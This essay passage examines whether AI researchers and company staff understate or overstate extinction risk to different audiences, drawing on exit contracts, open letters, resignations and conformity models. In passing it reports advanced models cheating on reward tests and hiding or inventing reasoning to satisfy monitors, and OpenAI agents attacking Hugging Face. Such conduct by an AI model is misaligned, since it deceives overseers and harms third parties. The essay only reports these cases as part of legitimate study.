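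Participants in a discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* had a similar disagreement over whether elites need a respectable, detailed case before they will act. One argued that timelines cause panic and invite quibbling over dates, and that elites will listen more readily once concern about AI is popular. In a separate discussion, a commenter worried that people who wrongly predict AI within a few years will not be believed the next time. Either argument could persuade a frightened researcher to keep a short timeline to herself. She would be following her colleagues' tactical advice, but they might think less of her if she were as cautious at a safety workshop. A safety community can thus encourage its members to sound more worried among themselves than they do to outsiders.

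In the comments on Soares's essay, a reader described safety researchers who wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. One commenter replied that it is easy to err in that direction, "and I've sometimes done so". Another said they had at times been more cautious in stating their views than they now wished, and that the prevailing advice to be cautious had contributed significantly. The last two comments are the clearest first-person accounts of conformity here, since each person admits to having held back, but neither says what they would have lost by being blunt.

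### How far to trust these accounts

A survey might show that researchers became more worried between 2022 and 2024, but a first-person account can reveal that one of them had avoided the subject because he wanted to believe his life's work was good. If the accounts are right, different remedies would help different people. Anonymity would help a researcher who fears colleagues, but not someone in Bengio's position before 2023, and the second commenter on Soares's essay mainly needed different advice.

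First-person accounts cannot show how common this pressure is. Suppose ten of 1,000 safety researchers have publicly admitted to softening their views. If everyone who did so has admitted it, the true share is 1%, but if only one in 50 has, it is 50%. Nobody knows which is closer. Many opinions also go unpublished for ordinary reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts, held because so many ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI laboratories and shared offices. Some of those people may have been afraid to publish, but others were probably too busy.

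Admitting to hiding an opinion can also do a person as much harm as stating it. A commenter on Taylor's essay gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and hides an unpopular opinion to protect that career. If the student writes under their real name that they are hiding their views, future employers will guess that those views are awkward. The people under the strongest pressure are therefore among the least likely to describe it.

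People also seem readier to see conformity in others than in themselves. Soares calls many of his allies cowardly, while the reader who reasoned from a 25% risk explained similar reticence as a considered judgment. Taylor and her critics each saw distorted incentives behind the forecasts they disagreed with. Any of them may be right, but someone who thinks the evidence is clear will naturally look for a social explanation for why others disagree.

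An admission that counts against the speaker's own side deserves more weight. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that safety colleagues do or do not push estimates up. A sceptic of AI risk says that they do. If sceptics would say this 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the listener should raise the probability from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that a safety researcher says it instead, and that safety researchers would say it 10% of the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false. The probability rises to 91%. If the safety researcher says nothing, it falls only to about 48%, because safety researchers would usually say nothing either way. (All these percentages are hypothetical.)

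Few of the accounts are strong by this standard. Bengio's admission embarrasses him, but it supports the side he has since joined, because it suggests that calm researchers are in denial. Soares's complaint suits his view that the danger is greater than people admit. The commenter who found the arguments for short timelines weaker than their proponents assume, but still good enough to act on, comes closer. However, that remark is about the quality of the arguments, not about pressure.

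None of these people admits to understating the risk to machine-learning colleagues or overstating it to safety colleagues. Only the two commenters on Soares's essay admit to saying something different from what they believed, and both understated the risk to outsiders. This does not show that overstatement is rare. A safety researcher who admits to having been too timid may gain respect from worried colleagues, whereas admitting to exaggeration would embarrass those colleagues and give sceptics a reason to distrust everything else the researcher has said.

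## What employees say under contract, after leaving and without their names

An employer's influence on what researchers say about AI risk should weaken when they leave, when the company drops a contract that forbids criticism, or when a journalist agrees not to name them. If the same people then describe a greater danger, the employer probably led them to understate it, and if they describe a smaller one, the employer probably rewarded alarm.

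The same change can also occur because new evidence has appeared in the meantime, or because the people who leave are more worried than the people who stay. Suppose an employee believes that the chance of extinction is 10%, thinks her company wants to hear 4%, and says 7%, halfway between the two. Over the next year, new evidence raises her belief to 15%. She resigns and says 15%, eight percentage points more than before. If she had stayed and again chosen the midpoint, she would have said 9.5%. The evidence therefore accounts for 2.5 of the eight points, and leaving accounts for 5.5.

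An observer could separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the employer by comparing her with a colleague who started with the same belief and stayed. If the evidence affected him equally, his answer rose from 7% to 9.5%, and subtracting his 2.5 points from her eight leaves 5.5 points for the employer's effect. But people who resign over safety are probably the ones the evidence alarmed most. If it left his belief unchanged at 10%, he still says 7%, and the observer would wrongly attribute all eight points to the employer.

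Employees who leave also face new audiences. A former employee may look for work at a safety organisation or feel a need to justify giving up a good salary, and either could make her sound more worried than she is.

### Contracts and departures up to 2024

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for research papers on sensitive topics. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. For one paper, on software that recommends content, a manager told the researchers to strike a positive tone. Reuters had seen internal correspondence, so this case does not depend on anyone's memory of feeling pressure. Google clearly wanted its researchers to sound less critical of technology it was using, though the papers had nothing to do with extinction.

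Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He added that Google had behaved very responsibly, and he did not say that anyone had told him to keep quiet. His explanation is at least as consistent with wanting to spare his employer embarrassment as with fearing a penalty. He had also recently come to believe that AI might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he had thought, so his warnings would probably have grown stronger even if he had stayed.

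Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organisation that supports people who report problems at AI companies. OpenAI has since removed the policy, and whistleblowers have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to investigate it.

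These terms make it harder to compare what people said before and after leaving. Former employees who had signed still had OpenAI as an audience, and those who said nothing critical in 2023 may have been satisfied with the company or may have been protecting money they could lose by criticizing it. A promise not to disparage OpenAI also restricts some statements more than others. A signer could probably still say that AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but would have been unwise to add that OpenAI was being careless about that risk.

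In June 2024, within weeks of OpenAI's retreat, Kokotajlo and twelve others published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

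| Signers of "A Right to Warn" | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current and former Google DeepMind employees | 2 | 0 |

All the signers endorsed the same text, so differences in belief are unlikely to explain who withheld their names. If the six anonymous signers had been picked at random from the eleven OpenAI signers, the chance that they included all four current employees would have been one in 22. This is decent evidence that working at OpenAI made people less willing to criticize AI companies by name. The only current employee of any company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade Research later interviewed.

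### What the law now protects

Employees have gained some legal protection since then. The Information reports that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law, include protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against such laws, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in Congress when AIWI assessed it. AIWI thought the bill already did most of what strong legislation should, and proposed five categories of amendments.

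In 2025, five of the six companies covered by AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* did not publish their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders could not tell what an employee risked by speaking up. OpenAI has since expanded its policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the earlier version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

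Whistleblower laws are mainly meant for people who report a specific danger or breach to a regulator or a manager. They would not necessarily help a researcher who posts on X that AI will probably kill everyone, because that is an opinion and discloses no wrongdoing. They also cannot protect researchers from every consequence of losing a job. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, points out that foreign researchers in the United States on visas such as the H-1B have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Around two thirds of the top AI researchers in the country studied elsewhere, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

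### A warning that the employer signs

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. Infobae reported 1,386 signers, about a hundred times as many as signed "A Right to Warn" two years earlier.

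The two totals measure different things, because the signers of "A Right to Warn" were criticising AI companies, whereas those of "Pacing the Frontier" included the people who run them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...*, lists Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. "Pacing the Frontier" also made a mild request. It did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

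Once a chief executive has signed a letter, an employee's signature is weak evidence of dissent. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees agree with a letter. If the company is silent, perhaps 30 of the 300 dare to sign. If the chief executive signs first, 270 of them might sign, along with 140 of the other 700 employees, either to show support for the boss or because they see no harm in it. The total rises from 30 to 410 although nobody has changed their mind. Because of pressure to conform, the first total understates the number who agree and the second overstates it.

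A signature is better evidence of what an employee thinks when the company's leadership has been dismissive of the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta once called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, so a junior researcher at Meta took a greater risk by signing than one at Anthropic, at least until Zhao's name was on the list. Some signers also added statements that went further than the common text. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Hadfield could have followed Amodei without writing that, so the statement is better evidence of what he thinks than his signature is.

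The forum proposal about visas suggests a way to count how many employees would go further than their employer. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for some months if a set number of colleagues at each leading company promised the same. The organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had joined, and until then would publish only a total for each company, under labels such as "Org. A" and "Org. B". Nobody would have to go first, a requirement that keeps people with high thresholds silent in Granovetter's model. But the organisers would have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal offers no way to do that. A low total would also be hard to interpret, since researchers who are frightened might still decline because they need the salary or think a pause would achieve nothing.

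### Coxon's resignation and the group chat

Six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. His colleagues' reactions are the most direct evidence so far that AI company staff say different things privately and publicly. The New York Times reported, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that one Anthropic employee wrote to others in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and that another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called that a good thing.

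If those messages are typical, many Anthropic employees had been telling one another things they did not tell the public. However, the report quotes only two people from the chat, and people tend to write "we all" when they feel strongly and the members who disagree stay quiet. A group chat is also an audience, and someone who thinks Coxon is exaggerating has little to gain by telling colleagues who are cheering him on, so a private conversation can exaggerate alarm just as an official statement can understate it.

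Coxon's own case is of limited use for comparing what researchers say before and after leaving. Almost nobody outside the companies had heard of him, so there is no well-known statement from his time as an employee to compare with what he said on leaving. He also changed his mind at about the time he became free to speak. He told the Times that the Hugging Face attack had increased his fears, and that his decision to leave was mostly gradual and emotional until something "snapped".

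He was not a typical employee either. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an article in The Wall Street Journal, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Since he changed jobs over safety and then resigned over it, he was probably more worried than most of his colleagues.

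By June 2025, at least ten people, some of them senior managers, had left leading AI companies over the dangers of the technology, according to an Axios count cited in Holod's *СМИ* (2025). In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described more departures and warnings, including an Anthropic researcher's departure, partly to write poetry. Even several dozen such people would be a small and unusual part of an industry with thousands of researchers.

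Statements from people who stayed are more informative. Within days of Coxon's post, several people with jobs to lose had spoken under their own names. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told the Times that people had kept quiet for a long time because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". Leahy lobbies for regulation, so he benefits if the public believes that insiders are secretly afraid. He also did not say whose judgment they feared. It could have been that of machine-learning colleagues, employers or journalists, and only fear of employers would be evidence of pressure from companies.

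Evan Hubinger's post backing Coxon shows what an employee could now say. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes the rest of the post, where he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence but was "trying its best". Coxon had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The two men agreed about the danger, but Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, was kinder to the company than Coxon, who had left. Hubinger may well be right about Anthropic, though one would also expect this disagreement if a company tolerates alarm about AI more than criticism of its own conduct.

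Steele's call was also close to her employer's position. That same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI had just appointed to its non-profit board, was more critical. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A board member has a duty to oversee the company and does not depend on a manager's approval, so Christiano's frankness shows little about what an ordinary employee could say.

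The Palisade interviews, which appeared online that autumn, show the same contrast. Nanda, who still works for Google DeepMind, gave a lower estimate than Geoffrey Irving, who has left both it and OpenAI. We would expect this order if employment lowers people's stated estimates, but the two men could easily disagree for other reasons. The interviews are better evidence that employees can now speak openly about extinction. In 2024 Nanda was the only current employee to sign "A Right to Warn" under his own name, but by late 2026 other current employees were also speaking openly under theirs. Some of them may have been waiting for someone else to go first, as Kuran's theory of sudden openness would predict, and others may have become frightened only after July.

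### What people say only without their names

In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the technical reasons. Models that earn rewards for passing tests learn to cheat on them, and the most advanced ones increasingly hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them. Some sources thought these problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

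Little of this was secret by then. Pachocki had already written under his own name that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The criticism of executives was new. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and the employees feared the companies would put profit before safety, Infobae reports. Employees who said this under their own names would be accusing their managers, which is a good reason to stay anonymous whatever the company's view on the probability of extinction.

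Anonymity also protects people who are wrong or have a grudge. Readers cannot check whether a source attended the meeting they describe, or recently lost an argument over their team's budget. Two dozen sources are a lot for a newspaper story but a small share of the two companies' staff, and employees content with their managers have little reason to contact a reporter. Both companies replied that they do hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down "even when it costs us".

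A survey could show how common such complaints are. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for staff at six companies, with questions about what stops people from raising concerns. To keep out impostors without recording anyone's identity, they include questions about trivial details that only an employee would know. All the questions are optional, including the one about where a person works. The results should help show how often people keep quiet, although people with a concern will be the most eager to answer. The organisers do not plan to ask for a probability of extinction, so the survey could not show whether employees who do speak understate their estimates.

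### Alarm as advertising

So far employers have mostly appeared as a reason to say less about risk, but many critics of AI companies suspect they are a reason to say more. On this view, a company that warns of extinction also advertises its product to investors and customers, because a machine that could wipe out humanity must be very powerful. Ghaffary mentions that critics also suspect leaders of wanting to look like the best guardians of a dangerous technology, or to encourage regulation that suits companies already ahead. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, from November 2025, Amodei answered the related charge that his company's approach is theatre. He said that people can already verify some of its claims, that others depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can".

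If the critics are right, employees of such a company have a reason to overstate the risk, particularly if they own shares in it. Those who leave and sell their shares should then sound calmer.

The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this suspicion in December 2024 by looking at who warns about AI. He argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that if talk of extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should be among the keenest to promote such talk, because they had gained the most from the boom. Nearly all of them did the opposite. The table combines his quotations with later figures from Ghaffary and Holod.

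| Company | Leader | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Up to 20% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chance of extinction is fairly high (2025) |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Fears of takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
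| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, chairman | Idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Has never worried about the technology (2023) |

Nvidia is the hardest case for the critics to explain. It makes most of the chips used to train large models, so it profits from almost anything that convinces people AI is powerful, yet Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. The other cases are weaker evidence. Microsoft and Amazon were already established and famous, so they did not need an alarming story to attract money. OpenAI and Anthropic started small and had to persuade investors and engineers that they were working on the most important technology in history. Alarm could have helped them do that, even if it was bad marketing for everyone else.

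Lovely also noticed that Altman had become more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In 2015 Altman said that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In late 2023 he said that he did not think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 does not mention extinction. Lovely thinks Altman meant what he said in 2015, and that investors, lawyers and regulators later gave him reasons to play the danger down. A commenter on the article thought Altman had exaggerated the danger while it brought OpenAI money and support, and stopped when it no longer did. In both interpretations his audience influenced what he said, but the statements alone cannot show which of them was sincere. Lovely allowed that Altman might also have changed his mind.

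By 2026 OpenAI sounded worried again. In August Axios wrote that it had swapped places with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two in public. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in the company's safety rules, and Altman said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". When Ghaffary asked for a comment on Coxon, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed her to an essay in which Pachocki warned about the current path of AI development. A researcher who repeated the company line would therefore have sounded calm in 2024 and alarmed in 2026, whatever they believed.

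The companies' lobbying is evidence against the idea that they warn about risk to attract regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the vetoed Californian safety bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that wanted strict rules would be unlikely to do this, but it might still want lenient ones, and AI companies have called for a watchdog modelled on Finra, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Bores's complaint also fits the simpler version of the marketing theory, in which companies use frightening talk to attract customers and lobbyists to prevent it from leading to regulation.

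Private remarks are a better test, because a warning that the public never hears can't serve as marketing. If alarm were mostly marketing, employees should be calmer among themselves than in interviews. Coxon claims instead that executives voice more fear in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him introducing that claim with "This is not a marketing stunt". About three years earlier, an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the question with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" told Lovely that they thought the concern was usually genuine. The messages from Anthropic's group chat are consistent with this. All of these accounts come from people inside the industry, who would rather not believe that their colleagues are frauds, but the accounts agree with one another, and one dates from before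 the events of 2026 and another from after.

The November report would also have been a strange advertisement, since its sources said that the companies could not control their best products. In early trading on the day it appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. Share prices fall for many reasons, so one morning's drop proves very little. But employees who own shares in a listed company can now see that a warning might reduce their savings, and a product described as too dangerous to release is hard to sell, so they probably have less to gain from sounding alarmed than they did when the company was young.

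### Which way employers push

Nearly all the well-known cases suggest that employers make people say less. After leaving, or when speaking anonymously, people have described greater danger or criticised their companies more harshly. But cases that point the other way would attract less attention, because a former employee who is less worried about AI is less newsworthy. Suppose that 20 researchers leave AI companies, and that ten now say they understated the danger while employed and ten say they exaggerated it. If newspapers report eight of the first ten and one of the second ten, readers will conclude that employers nearly always suppress alarm.

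Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, criticises predictions of an AI apocalypse as unscientific. She would be a counterexample if she had sounded more alarmed while she worked there, but she may always have been a sceptic.

The evidence of pressure is strongest for criticism of the company. OpenAI restricted such criticism in its exit agreements, its current employees hid their names in 2024 when most of the former ones did not, and the Axios sources insisted on anonymity to complain about their bosses. The evidence is much weaker for estimates of extinction risk. Hinton said that leaving let him speak more freely, and Coxon said that others soften their words, but neither gave an example of someone who stated one number at work and a different one elsewhere. At companies whose leaders warn of extinction themselves, an employee who puts the risk at 10% may not need to lower that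 estimate, and one who privately believes 1% may even feel some pressure to raise it.

Hubinger and Nanda have both given estimates in public while employed. If either leaves, someone could ask him the same question again within a few weeks, before the evidence has had much time to change, and also ask the colleagues who stayed.

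## Whether a gap shows which view is right

The gap, w(m − p), depends on what the researcher believes, what the audience expects and how much weight the researcher gives that expectation. The true risk does not appear in the formula, so a reader needs an extra premise to infer from AI researchers hiding their fears that the fears are justified, or from safety researchers exaggerating that the danger is small.

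### Two worlds with the same gaps

In one imaginary world, the true risk of extinction from AI is 2%, and in another it is 26%. The true risk here means the estimate someone would reach by weighing all the relevant evidence without mistakes. Up to now, researchers in both worlds have read the same papers and seen the same experiments, so they believe the same things and expect the same reactions from colleagues. A researcher who believes the risk is 10%, and who shifts her stated estimate halfway towards what her audience expects, therefore makes the same statements in both worlds.

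| | True risk is 2% | True risk is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 10% | 10% |
| What she says at a sceptical seminar (norm 2%) | 6% | 6% |
| What she says at a safety workshop (norm 26%) | 18% | 18% |
| Her gaps, in percentage points | −4 and +8 | −4 and +8 |
| Her most accurate figure | 6%, at the seminar | 18%, at the workshop |

Her wish to please the sceptics halves her error if the risk is 2%, and her wish to please the safety researchers halves it if the risk is 26%. Somebody who knew only her gaps could not tell which figure was right.

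Researchers might have found more warning signs in the more dangerous world than the example allows, but that relies on the extra premise that their beliefs tend to follow the truth. Suppose a belief of 10% is twice as common in the dangerous world as in the safe one. A listener who thought the two worlds equally likely should then raise the probability of the dangerous one to 67% on learning that the researcher believes 10%. The listener should make the same update if she had said 10% openly to everyone, because the gap adds no evidence beyond her belief.

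The hidden view has sometimes been right. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes how Lady Mary Wortley Montagu brought variolation to England from Turkey in the early 1700s. The procedure, which put pus from a smallpox infection into a small scratch, usually caused a mild illness and then immunity. Her physician, Charles Maitland, knew that it worked but hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians. We think he was right because of what happened to the patients. His embarrassment isn't evidence, since a geologist who privately believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old would also be embarrassed in front of colleagues, and in that case the colleagues are right.

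### Whether private views are better evidence

One might trust private views more than public ones because nobody is pressing people to hold them. Private views are certainly better evidence of what researchers believe, and they can also give a listener good reason to change their mind about the risk. If a researcher says 6% in public but believes 10%, someone who respects her judgment and took the 6% at face value should worry more on learning this, though someone who thinks her judgment is poor has no such reason.

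Private beliefs can also have social causes. A researcher who has assured colleagues for ten years that the risk is negligible may have come to believe it, like the speakers in the experiments on describing Donald, and an anonymous survey would count that belief as an independent opinion even though past pressure produced it. Who enters and leaves a field can make its average estimate of the risk too high or too low. If most researchers formed their opinion from the same few papers, an error in those papers could mislead all of them.

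The audience may know better than the speaker. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Many participants would therefore have been more accurate if they had given the group's forecast instead of their own.

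Suppose 100 researchers make independent errors of about 10 percentage points each. The average of their estimates will typically be off by only one point, so a researcher who moves halfway towards it cuts her own typical error from ten points to about five. But speakers can misjudge the norm, as Rob Bensinger did with other safety researchers. If all 100 move towards the same mistaken figure, averaging their answers won't cancel out that mistake. An outsider who wants to average their opinions should therefore usually prefer the private ones, even if some individuals would be more accurate in public.

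### How much public agreement is worth

Conformity makes agreement less informative, and a standard formula shows by how much. Suppose that n people give equally reliable estimates, each with an error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, it is larger:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average is then only as good as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates. Setting the expression equal to σ² divided by that smaller number gives:

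effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.1, 100 voices count as about nine, and at r = 0.5 they count as about two. Adding voices hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Even if the 1,386 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" had each given an estimate, they would have counted as about ten people at r = 0.1.

Conformity produces this correlation because every statement contains some of the same norm, including any error in it. Suppose the norm is as likely to be wrong as any one researcher's belief, and that all these errors are independent. If everyone gives the norm the same weight w, the correlation between their statements is:

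r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

If researchers move a quarter of the way towards the norm, their statements have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and if they move halfway, the correlation is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 can leave 100 researchers' statements with only as much information as nine independent ones. A listener who knew the norm and how far researchers had moved towards it could work out what each one believes, but the listeners in Braghieri's study of college students corrected only partly for social pressure.

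None of this makes the opposite view more likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, and that each researcher's opinion on this is right 60% of the time. If nine independent researchers all call the danger minor, the listener's estimate should fall to about 3%. If the nine count as only two independent opinions, it should fall to about 31%, and if they are only repeating what colleagues expect, it should stay at 50%. Learning of the conformity should therefore move the estimate back towards 50% but not past it. The same holds for nine safety researchers who all call the danger serious. Their agreement should raise the estimate to 97% if their opinions are independent, to 69% if they count as two, and not at all if they are only repeating a norm.

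Anonymous answers can be correlated too, because researchers read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations. If the correlation r were 0.1, the 1,580 respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey would also provide about as much information as ten independent people. Nobody appears to have measured r among AI researchers, and it could be much lower or higher than 0.1.

### Conformity in networks of researchers

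The formula treats everyone's error as fixed, but researchers keep learning from one another. Weatherall and O'Connor, who are philosophers of science, simulated this with communities that were mostly of ten scientists. Each scientist chooses between two methods, one of which works 50% of the time and the other, in the main example, 55%. At first they do not know which is better. In every round they try the method they prefer, see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They choose the method with the higher value of:

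(expected success rate) + k(neighbours who used it last time − neighbours who did not)

The number k measures how much the scientists care about conforming. At k = 0.1, one more neighbour on the side of the worse method gives that method an advantage of 0.2, four times the real difference in success rates. Even a scientist who knew exactly how well both methods worked would then choose the worse one.

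In randomly connected networks with no conformity, everyone settled on the better method and believed in it in 96% of runs. When the conformity parameter k was 0.1, communities chose the better method only 55% of the time. When k was 1, all ten scientists acted alike in 99% of runs, but they also agreed in belief in only about 16%. In the other unanimous runs, someone privately preferred the method that nobody was using. Sometimes the dissenter was right and sometimes the group was, and an observer who saw only their actions could not have told which.

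Conformity did more harm when there were more methods to choose from. With five methods and k at 0.5, the communities found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as picking at random would. Without conformity they found it more than 88% of the time. Conformity did less harm when the difference between the methods was bigger, because the data were clearer and people gained more by not conforming. Researchers assessing the danger from AI have little of that protection, since nobody can try both answers and compare the results.

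Weatherall and O'Connor also tested two close-knit groups joined by a single link, somewhat like machine-learning and safety researchers. When conformity was strong enough, the groups ended up permanently using different methods in a quarter to a half of runs. The scientist at the link saw the other group's data and learned which method was better. But if her own group used the worse one, she went along with it, so her colleagues never saw the results that might have persuaded them. A worried researcher in a sceptical department or a sceptic at a safety organisation could be in this position.

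Conformity does help in some models. In Kevin Zollman's, each person has one private piece of evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and people can share opinions but not data. When they adopt the majority view of their neighbours, they pool independent evidence and often become more accurate. The scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model can see one another's data, so they have little to gain from copying. AI researchers are somewhere in between. They can share experimental results, but their overall sense of how dangerous AI is rests on so many judgments that colleagues mostly have to accept or reject it as a whole.

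Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled what people say rather than what they do. Each person receives private evidence about which of two claims is true and then publicly endorses one of them. The benefit of endorsing a claim is:

α × (probability the person gives the claim) + (1 − α) × (share of neighbours who endorse it)

Suppose α is 0.6, so that honesty matters somewhat more to her than agreement. If all her neighbours reject a claim, she will endorse it only if she thinks it more than 83% likely. If they all endorse it, she will too, even if she thinks it only 17% likely. We therefore learn most about her belief when she contradicts everyone around her, and least when she agrees with them. By this reasoning, an estimate of 1% at a safety workshop or 40% at a sceptical seminar is unusually good evidence of what the speaker believes. But such statements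 are rare, and on average people reveal most about their beliefs when their neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures then cancel out.

Listeners in this model know that speakers may be conforming and allow for it. Mohseni and Williams prove that, in the long run, everyone in such a community comes to believe the truth and say it. The proof assumes that evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people may care almost only about accuracy. In their simulations, which ran for 100 turns, people did best when the network was a circle, with two neighbours each, and worst when one central person was everybody else's only neighbour. Weatherall and O'Connor found something similar at k = 0.1, where communities in a circle chose the better method 87% of the time. Adding one person connected to everybody cut this to 57%, because that person had the most influence and was also under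 the most pressure.

The two models give different long-run results mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from. In Mohseni and Williams's model, people keep receiving evidence whatever they say, whereas in Weatherall and O'Connor's, scientists learn only about methods that somebody tries. AI research has both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of whether conferences took such dangers seriously, and everyone could learn from the attack. But nobody learns whether an AI model conceals its goals unless a researcher thinks the question is respectable enough to study.

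*Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) uses a model to show that people who conform more have less influence on what their group eventually thinks. Tactful researchers may therefore have less influence on the field's opinion than blunt ones, who could be either its best thinkers or its cranks. *Truth Tracking Performance of Social Networks* (Hahn, Hansen and Olsson, 2020) found that close connections and clusters can make groups worse at finding the truth.

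Weatherall and O'Connor warn that their simulations show how conformity could cause such failures, not that it has done so in any real science. Doctors may also have rejected new treatments because they sincerely thought them implausible. The modellers can say that conformity does harm only because they decided in advance which method was better, and there is no known answer of this kind for AI risk.

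### Evidence about the risk itself

Finding out who is right requires looking at AI rather than at the people who talk about it. Part of the evidence consists of arguments, which a listener can judge without considering the speaker's career. If somebody claims that an intelligent system would resist being switched off, the listener can ask whether that follows from how developers train such systems. Experiments can test some of the premises, such as whether models cheat on tests or hide their reasoning.

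Experiments leave many questions unsettled because people draw different conclusions from the same result. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described significant disagreement over what would happen if AI could automate AI research. Some people expect enormous economic change, while others doubt it. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict the effects under several hypothetical conditions to find out where they disagreed most.

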